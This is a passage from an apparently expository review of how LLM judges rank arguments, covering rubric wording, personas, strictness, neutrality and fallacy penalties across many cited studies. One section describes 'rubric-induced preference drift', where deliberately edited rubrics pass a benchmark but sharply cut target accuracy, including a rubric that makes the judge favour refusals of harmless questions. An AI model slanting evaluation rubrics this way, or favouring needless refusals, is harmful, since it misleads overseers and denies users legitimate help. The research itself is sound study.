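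The experts who worked with Wachsmuth and colleagues did judge overall quality. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) describes their score as a "subjective weighting" of the 14 other qualities they rated. They agreed more about overall quality than about any of those 14. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.51 for overall quality and only 0.26 for emotional appeal. A narrower criterion is therefore not necessarily more reliable. If several weightings are valid, as Romberg and colleagues would presumably hold, it makes sense to state the weights. Better still, the judge can return separate scores for the user to combine, which makes it easy to see which arguments change rank under different weights.

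The choice of criteria has larger consequences when developers train a model on the resulting scores. Wang and colleagues took a version of LLaMA-8B that could search the web and trained it further on one criterion at a time. Before this training, it scored 0.652 on the subjective criteria and 0.643 on the objective ones. Training for logical validity raised the objective score only to 0.655 and cut the subjective score to 0.485. Training for emotional appeal raised the objective score nearly as much, to 0.650, and raised the subjective score to 0.670. These are single results for a small model, and the same scoring system provided both the training reward and the final scores.

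### A criterion that is only a name

A single word, such as "quality", can stand for several tests. Miyaguchi and Johnston had six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, released in 2024 and 2025, evaluate the Touché replies. The annotators judged that 24% of the replies met the Quality criterion. Of the replies that each model passed on Quality, the annotators had passed only 15% to 18%, a smaller share than picking replies at random would have given.

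The models probably scored Quality by a different standard from the official one, which is whether the reply follows from the retrieved arguments. The evaluation prompt that Miyaguchi and Johnston print has fields for the issue, the argument and the counterargument, but none for the retrieved arguments, so a model given this prompt can't check whether the reply follows from them. It can still judge whether the reply is fluent and well reasoned, and a claim copied word for word looks poor by that standard.

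The models' verdicts nevertheless correlated strongly with each other, with correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.91 on Quantity, Quality and Relation. Miyaguchi and Johnston conclude that this agreement does not prove the verdicts correct. They also conclude that "Quality" can cover factual accuracy, support from evidence, sound reasoning and usefulness, and they recommend scoring these separately. In one of their examples, a user argued that the Earth is round, and the system, which was supposed to disagree, agreed. The annotators failed the reply on all four criteria, but all six models passed it on all four.

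### Structural robustness and persuasion

Misra and colleagues compared two criteria that seem especially different: how well an argument survives the attacks in a debate, and how convincing people find it. Their method, GRASP, calculates an argument's strength from the attacks on it and the counterattacks on its attackers. They applied it to online debates in which readers had voted for the more convincing side. They started with 78,376 debates but kept only 6,967, mainly because most had fewer than five votes. GRASP predicted that the side whose arguments had the higher total strength would win the vote.

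It was right 49.3% of the time. Always choosing the side against the motion would have been right about 59% of the time. The correlation between the difference in strength and the margin of the vote was −0.009.

Misra and colleagues infer that structural robustness and persuasive success are different. The two surely differ by definition, but this test is weak evidence that they are unrelated in practice. The researchers found the attacks with RoBERTa-large-MNLI instead of the judges from their main experiment. RoBERTa is an older and much smaller language model, trained to recognise contradictions between short texts, whereas online debaters often write long turns that concede one point and dispute another. If the model misread many of these turns, the strengths calculated from its output would be close to noise, which would also predict winners at chance. Four simpler ways of scoring arguments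 from the same attacks did no better, with accuracies of 50.7% to 50.8%.

Adding up the strengths of each side's arguments loses information too, because one very strong rebuttal can win over an audience without changing the total much. Readers may also have voted for the side they already agreed with, which no measure of the arguments could predict.

The human data also give some reason to doubt that the true correlation is zero. Structural robustness is a narrow form of dialectical quality, and the crowdworkers' scores for dialectical and rhetorical quality correlated at 0.61. The true correlation could be much weaker than 0.61, because "useful in a debate" is a much looser test than surviving every attack. Repeating the experiment with attacks checked by hand would help to settle the question. Until then, a user who wants persuasive arguments shouldn't rank by structural robustness, but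 the test doesn't show that audiences ignore rebuttals.

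## How the wording of a rubric moves the verdict

Suppose a user wants a judge to rank arguments only by their logic. The user could instruct it to rank arguments higher if their conclusions follow from their premises, or to rank arguments lower if their conclusions don't follow. Both instructions state the same standard, so if the two rankings differed by more than reruns of the same prompt do, the difference would be an unintended effect of the wording.

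Very little research on edits to a rubric's wording concerns arguments. One older study changed the wording of a question about who won a debate, and a newer one includes a set of argumentative student essays. The other studies deal with summaries, factual statements, search results, chat answers and records of what AI agents did. Their judges are the same kind of model, so wording can probably mislead a judge of arguments in the same ways. The effects may differ in size, because size depends on how close the items are in quality and on whether the judge gives scores or picks winners.

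### The same item under two wordings

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges from eight developers, not including OpenAI, on 880 items that people had already labelled. In four separate tasks, the judges decided whether a statement was true, rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, picked the more relevant of two passages, and picked the better of two chat answers. Each task has five instructions meant to be equivalent, and each item comes with two of them. One coherence instruction begins "Rate the coherence of this text", and another begins "How coherent is the following text?"

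Each judge answers every instruction twice, to account for verdicts that change between identical runs. The researchers take the share of items that get the same verdict under both wordings and subtract the share that get the same verdict when one wording is repeated.

Suppose a judge gives verdict k with probability pₖ under one wording and qₖ under the other. Two runs under different wordings agree with probability Σpₖqₖ. Two runs under the same wording agree with probability Σpₖ² or Σqₖ², depending on the wording. The expected difference is

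Σpₖqₖ − ½(Σpₖ² + Σqₖ²) = −½Σ(pₖ − qₖ)²

The effect of rewording can be measured as the rate at which a judge's verdicts match across two wordings, minus the average rate at which they match when the same wording is rerun. The difference is zero only if both wordings produce the same probabilities, and otherwise negative. If a judge answers "yes" 90% of the time under one wording and 70% under the other, its verdicts match 66% of the time across wordings and 70% of the time on reruns, a difference of −0.04. A judge with no rerun noise would get the same −0.04 if its verdict changed on one item in 25. The measure can therefore understate how much wording affects a noisy judge, so Bellibatlu and colleagues set aside any result where a judge's verdicts matched on reruns for fewer than 90% of items.

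| Task | Answer | Judges counted | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 |
| Truth of a statement | yes or no | 24 | 0.057 |
| Better chat answer | A or B | 20 | 0.045 |
| More relevant passage | A or B | 24 | 0.034 |

Much of the coherence effect comes from the five-point scale, which gives a verdict more ways to change. Grouping the scores into high (4 or 5) and low reduced the loss from 0.181 to 0.074. But a two-way choice can hide a change, because a judge's preference for A may weaken from near certainty to almost nothing without changing the winner.

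Some judges lost much more agreement than others. On coherence, a small Llama model lost 0.332 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.062. But larger models are not always steadier, since the largest of three Qwen3 sizes lost the most agreement on the relevance task.

Choosing between chat answers is the task most like comparing arguments in pairs. If rewording reversed 4.5% of pairs beyond rerun noise, about 9 of the 190 pairs among twenty arguments would change order, giving a τ of about 0.91. Changing the judge has a much larger effect, since the judges that Misra and colleagues compared disagreed on about a third of pairs. But the chat pairs were fairly easy. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear human majority, and the votes were unanimous on three quarters of them. Competent arguments of similar quality would probably change places more often.

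The estimate also assumes that the instructions are equivalent, which nobody checked independently for this version of the benchmark. One chat instruction calls for the "better" response and another for the "stronger" one. This difference hardly matters for chat answers, but when the judge compares arguments, "better" might include style or honesty and "stronger" might not. A judge could then be right to change its verdict when one word replaces the other.

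### When "yes" changes its meaning

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark after review, partly because of an error in how they compared the judge's answers. Most of the factuality instructions asked whether a statement was correct, but one asked whether it contained factual errors and told the judge to answer "no" if it was accurate. The right answer for a true statement was therefore "yes" under most of the instructions and "no" under that one. They compared the answers without adjusting for the reversed question, so a judge that answered both versions correctly appeared inconsistent.

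The apparent flip rate was nearly the same for every judge, which suggests a fault in the test, because real sensitivity to wording varies between models. Researchers can avoid the problem by translating each answer into its meaning before comparing them, or by leaving out reversed questions, as the new version does.

Asking a model which side lost a debate, instead of which side won, can make its verdicts less accurate. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as debate judges. When the prompt asked for the loser, GPT-3.5 did worse than random guessing, while GPT-4 did only slightly worse than when asked for the winner. Both models are now old, and current ones probably handle the reversal better, but there is still little reason to ask for the weakest argument first.

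### From changed verdicts to changed rankings

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) compared five wordings of each judging prompt, using five LLM judges and 12 datasets of dialogues, answers and summaries. It measured agreement with Fleiss' κ (kappa), where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When judges received an identical prompt five times, agreement was 0.89. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the detailed results, although the paper's text gives 0.24 without explaining the difference. Ten people who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80, but the researchers rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1, which may make people look more consistent than they were.

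One study also ranked four language models by the quality of their answers, using different wordings of the rubric. On one set of everyday dialogues, the ranking was the same under every wording (τ = 1.00). When the models were ranked by the correctness of their answers to factual questions, the average τ was only 0.18, and two models traded first place.

This is surprising because the individual verdicts were steadier for correctness (κ = 0.47) than for the open-ended scoring used on the dialogues (0.28). A likely explanation is that each model's rank depends on its average over 100 answers. Many changed verdicts cancel out in an average, so the order holds if the models are far apart. If they are close, as strong models may well be on factual questions, a few changes can reorder them. A holistic ranking of arguments is likely to be less stable than a ranking of models, because the judge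 places each argument only once, with no averaging, and the arguments are often close.

Subasic and colleagues found no single best phrasing. The wording that agreed most with human scores differed between datasets, and its correlation with those scores was at most 0.02 higher than the default wording's. Prompts that were closer in meaning, according to a standard similarity program, produced no more agreement than the others.

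### Rewordings that make the judge stricter

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both intended and unintended shifts in verdicts. The judge reads a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then decides whether the agent behaved safely. To test for unintended shifts, they reworded the policy without changing its content, and three annotators checked that its force, scope and exceptions stayed the same. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the variation from rerunning the judge on the same prompt. Moving the exceptions into a section at the front had the largest effect in three of the four judges.

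To test edits that should change verdicts, Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, for example by forbidding only "clear and significant violations" instead of "any violation". This changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all of them from unsafe to safe, as it should. They conclude that judges respond about as strongly to these edits as to edits that shouldn't change verdicts, and cannot tell the two apart. Their figures don't support this very well, since the smallest intended effect is more than three times the largest unintended one. The equivalent rewrites had no effect on a larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, beyond the variation between reruns.

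A change to a rubric's threshold can look like a minor stylistic edit. Replacing "must not" with "should avoid" weakens a rule, and so does changing "penalise unsupported claims" to "penalise clearly unsupported claims" in a debate rubric.

A rubric's tone may have a similar effect without an explicit change of threshold. Pol and Xie (2025), in *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade ten history essays from 0 to 6 with three versions of the official rubric. With the neutral original, the models matched the human experts' scores about 74% of the time. Their scores averaged 0.2 points above the experts' with an affirming version and 1.2 points below with a version framed around deficiencies.

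Ten essays are far too few for a precise estimate. Whether the shift was unintended is also debatable. Pol and Xie used a similarity program to check that the meaning stayed the same, but such a program can easily miss a change in strictness. A human teacher might also mark more harshly with a rubric that focused on deficiencies.

Harsher marking changes a ranking only if it lowers some scores more than others. If it mostly penalised average essays, for instance, they would drop to the level of weak ones. A holistic ranking has no scores to lower, but negative wording in the rubric could still draw the judge's attention to faults. A cautious argument with little to criticise might then move above a more ambitious one.

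### How an edit passes its test and still does harm

People who revise a rubric usually check it against a benchmark, a set of items with known human verdicts. A revision can pass this check and still make the judge worse on other material.

Suppose a team has 100 pairs of economic arguments and knows which argument people preferred in each pair. Its judge agrees with people on 73 pairs. The team changes "well supported" to "supported by concrete detail", gets 73 again, and adopts the new rubric. The judge may have corrected eight verdicts and made eight new errors, leaving the total unchanged. Or perhaps no verdict changed, because in economic debates the better-supported argument usually has more concrete detail too, so the judge picks the same winner under both rubrics.

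The team then uses the new rubric for moral debates, where one argument may reason carefully from a principle while the other describes a vivid case that proves little. Switching from the old rubric to the new one consistently moves the verdict from the first argument to the second. The benchmark had too few such pairs to reveal this.

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, call this rubric-induced preference drift. By their definition, a judge's agreement with a trusted reference holds up on the benchmark after an edit but falls on the target, meaning the data on which the judge will actually work. They tested it with pairs of chat answers. In the worst case, the judge had to pick the less harmful answer:

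| Rubric | Accuracy on the benchmark | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.6% | 82.6% |
| Edited | 70.6% | 54.7% |

The edited rubric looked like a small improvement, but it lowered the judge's accuracy on the target by 27.9 percentage points, to little better than chance. *When Rubrics Backfire*, another version of the work, also reports this drop as its main figure. The largest drop for helpfulness was 9.5 points.

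Human evaluators in a blind comparison tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals, so a careful reader might not have noticed anything wrong. One edited rubric favoured short answers, so the judge chose a minimal reply over a more informative one. Another treated refusal as the safest response, so the judge preferred refusals even when the question was harmless.

These are worst cases, since the researchers searched for harmful rubrics. Their comparison with ordinary refinement, which only tries to improve benchmark accuracy, is more relevant to most users. With ordinary refinement, target accuracy fell in seven of 12 combinations of judge and data, rose in four and stayed the same in one. The changes ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 8.1. Ordinary editing can therefore also change accuracy, but the direction is hard to predict, and a team can only find out by testing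 the rubric on the kind of debates it will be used for.

### More detail and separate criteria

Many rubric edits are meant to explain a criterion better or make it easier to apply. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues studied such edits with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026). ("Autorater" is another word for judge.) They used 250 answers to 50 written instructions and three sets of student essays, one of them argumentative, from a collection of more than 21,000. They measured agreement with human scores using Kendall's τ.

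Asking about each criterion in a separate request often worked better than asking about them all at once. The difference was largest for the written instructions, where the judge answered yes-or-no questions about whether an answer met each requirement. With GPT-4o, τ was 0.464 for separate requests and 0.167 for a single one, and Llama's figures were almost identical. Judges that received all the questions together leaned heavily towards "yes", perhaps because their first answers influenced the later ones.

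Separate requests made less difference on the argumentative essays. The researchers then added background information and three scored examples to these requests. With GPT-4o, this raised agreement on all five criteria, for instance from 0.452 to 0.554 on word choice. With Llama, the same additions lowered agreement on word choice from 0.547 to 0.507, and agreement on two other criteria also fell significantly. A rubric that works well with one judge may therefore need retesting before it is used with another.

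The study doesn't settle whether one overall score (a holistic rubric) is better for ranking than several separate ones (an analytic rubric). With the written instructions, overall scores agreed more with people's scores than separate scores did (for GPT-4o, τ was 0.536 for overall scores and 0.464 for separate ones). But Huynh and colleagues compared the judge's overall scores with people's overall scores, and its separate scores with people's separate scores, so the human standard changed along with the rubric.

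*Evaluating the Evaluator*, by Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, found that longer definitions made little difference for some older models. It covered 34 criteria in eight datasets of summaries, stories, dialogues and reasoning problems. GPT-4 Turbo's scores had a correlation of 0.414 with human scores when the prompt only asked about quality. Naming the criterion raised this to 0.468, and adding a full definition with a description of each score raised it to 0.469. Some smaller models gained more, but Phi-3 got worse. These results suggest that a long definition of a familiar criterion often adds little, although individual verdicts can change even when the correlation barely does.

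A rubric can also be too insensitive to flaws in an answer. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu kept the rubrics fixed and damaged the answers in two benchmarks, HealthBench and WildBench. Scores fell sharply when they reversed the meaning of sentences, but much less when they added irrelevant material, which often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score dropped by a quarter. Some tolerance is reasonable, because an irrelevant sentence doesn't make the rest of an answer wrong. But a debate rubric with this weakness would do little to discourage padding, even if rewording the rubric didn't change its verdicts.

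### Is prompt sensitivity exaggerated?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity of language models to wording comes from crude grading. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 wordings. Automatic grading methods may look for an answer in an exact format, or check which option the model assigns the highest probability. A model that gives the right answer in an unexpected form then gets no credit, and because the form of its answers varies with the prompt, its score does too.

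With automatic grading on one science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording. When another language model graded the answers, this variation almost vanished, and the average correlation between rankings of four models under different wordings rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Human graders also found that the correctness of the answers changed little with the wording.

This is good evidence about the models that took the tests but much weaker evidence about judges, because the researchers varied the test question and kept the judge's instructions essentially the same. Their judge also had an easier job than ranking arguments, since it only had to decide whether an answer matched a known correct one. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that if judges replace automatic graders, the judges' own sensitivity to wording still has to be measured.

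However, the objection does apply to some results about judges. In one of the tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable answers 33% of the time under one set of wordings and 12% under the other. Their method counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement, so part of the apparent change in judgement was a formatting problem, and they excluded the result for that reason. Anyone who compares ranking prompts should check for missing or invented labels before calculating τ.

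### Random flips and directional drift

Verdicts can change in two ways that need different remedies. A random flip happens when a judge doesn't consistently favor either argument. Directional drift happens when a rubric's wording makes one kind of argument win more often.

Taking the majority verdict over repeated runs reduces random flips. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of chat answers 50 times each, with the order of the answers shuffled. A single run picked the same winner as the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. A majority vote over 11 runs did so 95% of the time.

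A majority vote over repeated runs doesn't remove drift caused by the rubric's wording, and it can make the result worse, because it favors whichever verdict is more likely on a single run. Suppose a judge picks the better of two arguments 80% of the time, and each run is independent. A majority of 11 runs then picks the better argument 99% of the time. If a new wording lowers the single-run rate to 40%, the majority picks the better argument only 25% of the time.

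Yagubyan found some evidence that a prompt's wording can change the verdict. Two prompts that were meant to be equivalent produced different majority winners in 5 of 20 cases, even after 20 runs with each prompt. Some of these cases may have been near-ties, in which the majority could change by chance, so the effect of the wording is uncertain.

The direction of the changes helps distinguish drift from chance. Suppose a user rewrites a rubric and 12 of 100 verdicts change. If six change in favour of the longer argument and six against it, there is no sign of drift towards length. If 11 change in its favour and one against, drift is likely, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. Length, side and emotional tone are sensible features to check, but the judge may have drifted towards something else.

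Using several judges helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Ding and colleagues tested a majority vote of three judges on their harmful rubrics. It recovered between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points of lost accuracy, and in the worst case 25.7 of the 27.9 points lost were not recovered. All three judges used the same rubric, so their errors tended to coincide.

Locking the text of a rubric prevents later edits from shifting the verdicts, but it also preserves any slant already there. Averaging verdicts over several wordings has a better chance of reducing that slant, since one wording may favour detail and another brevity. However, paraphrases of a single rubric can share its slant. If the original rewards "concrete detail", five faithful paraphrases will too.

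## Giving the judge a role

Many ranking prompts begin by telling the model who or what it is, a role that researchers call a persona. One of the rewrites by Misra and colleagues addresses an expert adjudicator and the other "a rigorous logic engine". The practice is nearly as old as ChatGPT. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) mentions a popular Reddit post from June 2023 that recommended the formula "Act as a {role}". Researchers have mostly tested personas on models that answer questions, much less often on judges, and apparently never on a judge that ranks arguments.

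### What a role could change

A role might make the judge more accurate. The words "expert adjudicator" could lead a model to draw on what it has learned about debate judging, which would move its ranking closer to one by trained human adjudicators. A researcher would need that human ranking to tell whether the role had improved the model's ranking or only changed it.

A role might also change which features of an argument the judge counts. In the monopoly debate, a "logic engine" role might lower argument E, about lonely users, and raise argument A, which gives an explicit chain of causes. If the role has this effect, arguments of one kind should move together across many debates. If the prompt's criteria already ask only for logic, the role shouldn't change anything. If they also include impact, the role conflicts with them.

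A role might also make the judge stricter. As with a harshly worded rubric, if this lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same unless two weak arguments end up tied at the lowest possible score.

The role may also do nothing, in which case rankings with and without it differ no more than two runs of the same prompt.

### Expert roles outside judging

Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave nine open-weight models 27 tasks with checkable answers, with and without a line such as "You are an expert in biology". The expert line helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks when the line named a fairly specific field, such as ancient history. Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on, when the line named a very narrow speciality, such as Minoan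 civilisation.

Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, sometimes did much more damage, lowering performance by up to almost 30 percentage points. That figure comes from the worst detail in each set, so the typical loss was smaller, but a favourite colour shouldn't affect performance at all. A role can evidently change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the role's meaning. Comparing "logic engine" with no role therefore can't show that the word "logic" made the difference.

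Other work also finds modest effects. According to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues found small, hard-to-predict effects on multiple-choice questions. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions. The overall differences were small, but answers written in a role seemed more expert and better structured, and were less readable and direct. These are mostly changes of style, so they would not appear in the output of a judge that returns only a list of labels.

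### Roles given to judges

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) uses the published role most similar to the "logic engine" role. The role's prompt begins "You are a logic-focused evaluator" and tells the judge to check whether conclusions follow from premises and to ignore style, tone and length. Five small models judged whether answers to mathematics, science and general questions were correct, using this role, five other roles or no role. The prompt included the right answer. Each model judged 64,824 answers under each role, once with a one-word verdict and once with reasoning first.

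| Judge | One word, no role | One word, logic role | Reasoning, no role | Reasoning, logic role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.8% | 87.1% | 83.7% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6% | 89.7% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 87.8% |
| Phi-4 | 89.6% | 89.9% | 87.2% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 88.2% | 87.5% | 87.6% | 86.5% |

Only Qwen3-4B gained more than half a point in accuracy, and only when it gave one-word verdicts. All six roles raised its accuracy in that setting, and the lenient teacher role did so almost exactly as much as the logic evaluator role, so the emphasis on logic probably contributed little to the gain.

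Roles that told the judge how strict to be had the largest effects. The lenient teacher role lowered Llama's accuracy on one-word verdicts from 86.8% to 76.6%. A strict academic reviewer role lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when the model reasoned before giving its verdict. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on one-word verdicts stayed within 0.2 points of its usual level under every role.

Laddha and colleagues conclude that the best judges resist personas, but their task made this fairly easy. The judge had an answer key and was told to look only at the final answer, so it should have disregarded a role about reasoning. A judge of arguments has no answer key, so a role can influence its verdict more.

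*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested roles on a task closer to argument ranking. Six judges scored 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5, using a baseline prompt, a strict role or a lenient role. The correlations in the table are Spearman's ρ between the judges' scores and people's scores.

| Role | Essays: mean score | Essays: ρ | Summaries: mean score | Summaries: ρ |
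|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.35 | 0.504 | 3.94 | 0.458 |
| Strict | 2.73 | 0.499 | 3.67 | 0.447 |
| Lenient | 3.57 | 0.478 | 4.23 | 0.417 |

The strict role lowered the scores substantially but barely changed how well the judges' rankings matched people's (p = 0.54 for essays and 0.21 for summaries). We would expect this if the role lowered every score by about the same amount. But the order could still have changed, because two rankings that each have a correlation of 0.5 with a third can have a correlation as low as −0.5 with each other. Comparing each judge's rankings under the two prompts would show whether it did.

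These roles also came with instructions. Under the strict prompt for essays, the judge had to assume that the essay had flaws and could give no more than 3 on a criterion without specific evidence. The baseline prompt for summaries already specified a "strict and consistent evaluator", so the summary comparison was between a strict judge and a very strict one.

Letting a strict and a lenient judge discuss their scores made the rankings worse, lowering their correlation with human judgments to 0.424 for essays and 0.409 for summaries. Song and colleagues mainly blame the roles. That explanation fits the essay rankings less well than it fits the scores, which ended up below the midpoint between the two roles' separate scores. Two judges with the same neutral role reached a correlation of only 0.451 on essays after a discussion, so most of the loss on essays occurred without any difference in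 roles.

A prompt can change how strict a judge is without giving it a role. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent models on marking 600 answers as correct or incorrect. More detailed prompts rarely changed accuracy, but the share of errors that were too lenient fell by 28.9 percentage points. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, or wrong on about 21 answers each, so the drop amounts to roughly six errors per judge.

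### Sceptical clauses and the size of the judge

The nearest controlled evidence on debate judging concerns instructions about attitude, which often accompany a role. In one experiment in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a judge decided whether a program written by another model, the proposer, solved a programming problem. The judge saw about 975 such programs in four formats. In the two single-speaker formats, it saw either the program alone or the program with the proposer's defence of it. In the other two, a critic also took part, either giving only an initial opinion or debating the proposer.

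The original prompt had four clauses that the researchers describe as sceptical. The clauses told the judge to work through an example itself, treat the proposer's defence as biased, reject a program only if it could name an input on which the program failed, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. The last two, however, favour the proposer. The researchers removed all four after noticing that the judge sometimes rejected programs that both debaters considered correct. The judge tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic errors.

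They measured the result with macro-F1. For each verdict, F1 combines precision P (how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict) with recall R (how many of the cases that deserve the verdict receive it):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 for "correct" and F1 for "incorrect". It penalises a judge that always gives the same verdict. If 75% of programs were correct, a judge that approved everything would have an accuracy of 0.75 but a macro-F1 of 0.43.

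| What the judge saw | 35B, original | 35B, simpler | 122B, original | 122B, simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Program and defence | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Program and critic's opinion | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |

The two judges were Qwen models with 35 and 122 billion parameters. Removing the clauses raised the smaller judge's macro-F1 by more than 0.08 in the single-speaker formats but had little effect when a critic took part. The larger judge's score changed by no more than about 0.015 in any format. The likely explanation is that the clauses pushed the smaller judge to overrule correct programs, while the larger judge could check a program well enough to avoid this. A critic's opinion gave the smaller judge something better to rely on than the counterexamples it invented.

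The simpler prompt had the opposite effect on gpt-oss-20B, a judge from another family, and lowered its macro-F1 in every format, by 0.024 to 0.069. Part of the drop may be a formatting problem, because the share of readable verdicts in full debates fell from over 99% to 87%. The clauses apparently also helped this judge keep to the required output format.

These are verdicts on code, so they are weak evidence for the size of any effect on a ranking of arguments. They do suggest looking for an effect when a judge ranks independently written arguments. The judge then has no critic to rely on, and an instruction to be sceptical could lead a weak judge to invent faults. In a debate where speakers answer each other, the opponents' replies might reduce this effect.

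### Telling the judge to ignore its own view

The adjudicator prompt tells the judge to set aside its own stance on the motion, and there is some evidence that judges need this instruction. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that LLM judges strongly favoured their preferred stance on questions without a consensus. It measures neutrality by the share of comparisons that a judge calls a tie. This is a demanding standard, since a judge may have good reasons to think that one side argued better, and it can't be applied to prompts that forbid ties.

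*PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges with different political leanings to rate how far left or right an answer leaned. Their average ratings were 50.1 for a clearly left-wing answer, −62.3 for a clearly right-wing one and 15.5, or slightly left, for a balanced one. All three judges rated the balanced answer similarly, so averaging over politically varied judges may not remove a slant. But the check covered only three answers, and rating an answer's politics is a different task from rating its quality.

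No published study seems to have compared the same prompt with and without a neutrality instruction to test whether the instruction helps. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) lists as open the closely related question of how much a judge's prior beliefs affect its comparisons when it is prompted to assess specific qualities of the arguments.

The adjudicator prompt may have only limited success because it also asks whether premises are true. Suppose the motion is to abolish the minimum wage, and one argument claims that minimum wages destroy jobs. To assess that claim, the judge has to use its beliefs about wages and employment, which are probably much of the basis for its stance. The instruction can plausibly stop a judge from rewarding an argument merely for reaching a conclusion it agrees with, but those beliefs will still affect how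 it assesses the premises.

A test could start by asking several judges, in a separate request, which side of each motion they favour. Ten arguments for a motion and ten against it form 100 opposing pairs. Suppose judges that favour the motion put the supporting argument first in 65 of these pairs, and judges that oppose it do so in 50. Better arguments on the supporting side wouldn't explain the gap of 15, because both groups judge the same pairs. If the gap shrinks when the prompt includes the neutrality instruction, the instruction works. If the gap reverses, the judges are overcorrecting by marking down the side they favour.

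If the instruction reverses the order of 15 of the 190 pairs for a single judge, the τ between its rankings with and without the instruction is about 0.84. This shift would be intended, because the user asked the judge to disregard its opinion.

### Testing the role line alone

No published study seems to isolate the phrase "logic engine" either. The logic role that Laddha and colleagues tested has six sentences, and most of them tell the judge what to check or ignore, so even a large effect wouldn't have shown what the role's title does on its own.

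A single-line ablation, which changes one line of the prompt and keeps everything else fixed, would answer the question. The opening of the logic-engine prompt also includes the task of comparing debating points, so every version should keep that part. The four versions would give the judge no role, the logic-engine role, the expert-adjudicator role, and an irrelevant role of similar length, such as "a keen amateur gardener". The same judge would rank the same debates twice under each version, with the arguments in the same order.

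Suppose two runs without a role differ on 10 of 190 pairs. If adding the logic engine role changes 12 pairs, the role has almost no effect. If the logic engine and gardener roles each change 25, having a role affects the judge, but there is no sign yet that the role's meaning matters. If the logic engine changes 25 and the gardener 11, the phrase "logic engine" probably has an effect of its own, and the next step is to check whether the arguments that moved up are the ones people consider more logical.

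A role may change the ranking more when the prompt asks only for the "strongest" arguments than when a detailed rubric defines strength, so users should test the role with the rubric they intend to use.

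## Telling the judge to rank fallacious arguments lower

The logic-engine prompt tells the judge to rank arguments lower if they rely on fallacies. It leaves the judge to recognise a fallacy, decide how much it damages the argument, and choose how many places to move the argument down.

Whether a judge recognises a fallacy depends on which errors count as fallacies, and published lists vary in length. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of US presidential debates labelled for six types of fallacy. *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) used 20 types for widely shared Italian social media posts, including vagueness, slogans and loaded language. With that list, each of the two expert annotators marked nearly four passages per post on average. A judge that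 defined fallacies as broadly would find something to penalise in most arguments.

The seriousness of a fallacy is harder to judge because it depends on how much of the argument rests on it. An overgeneralisation in one of three independent reasons leaves two good reasons, but it leaves none if the whole argument rests on it. Fallacy benchmarks usually record only whether a fallacy is present and which type it is, so they don't measure how well models judge its seriousness.

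How far the judge moves flagged arguments down can matter more than either. Suppose a judge flags 7 of 20 arguments, spread evenly through its ranking. If it moves each one down one place, at most 7 of the 190 pairs change order, and τ between the old and new rankings is at least about 0.93. If it moves all seven to the bottom, about 45 pairs change order and τ drops to about 0.52.

### Sound arguments that resemble fallacies

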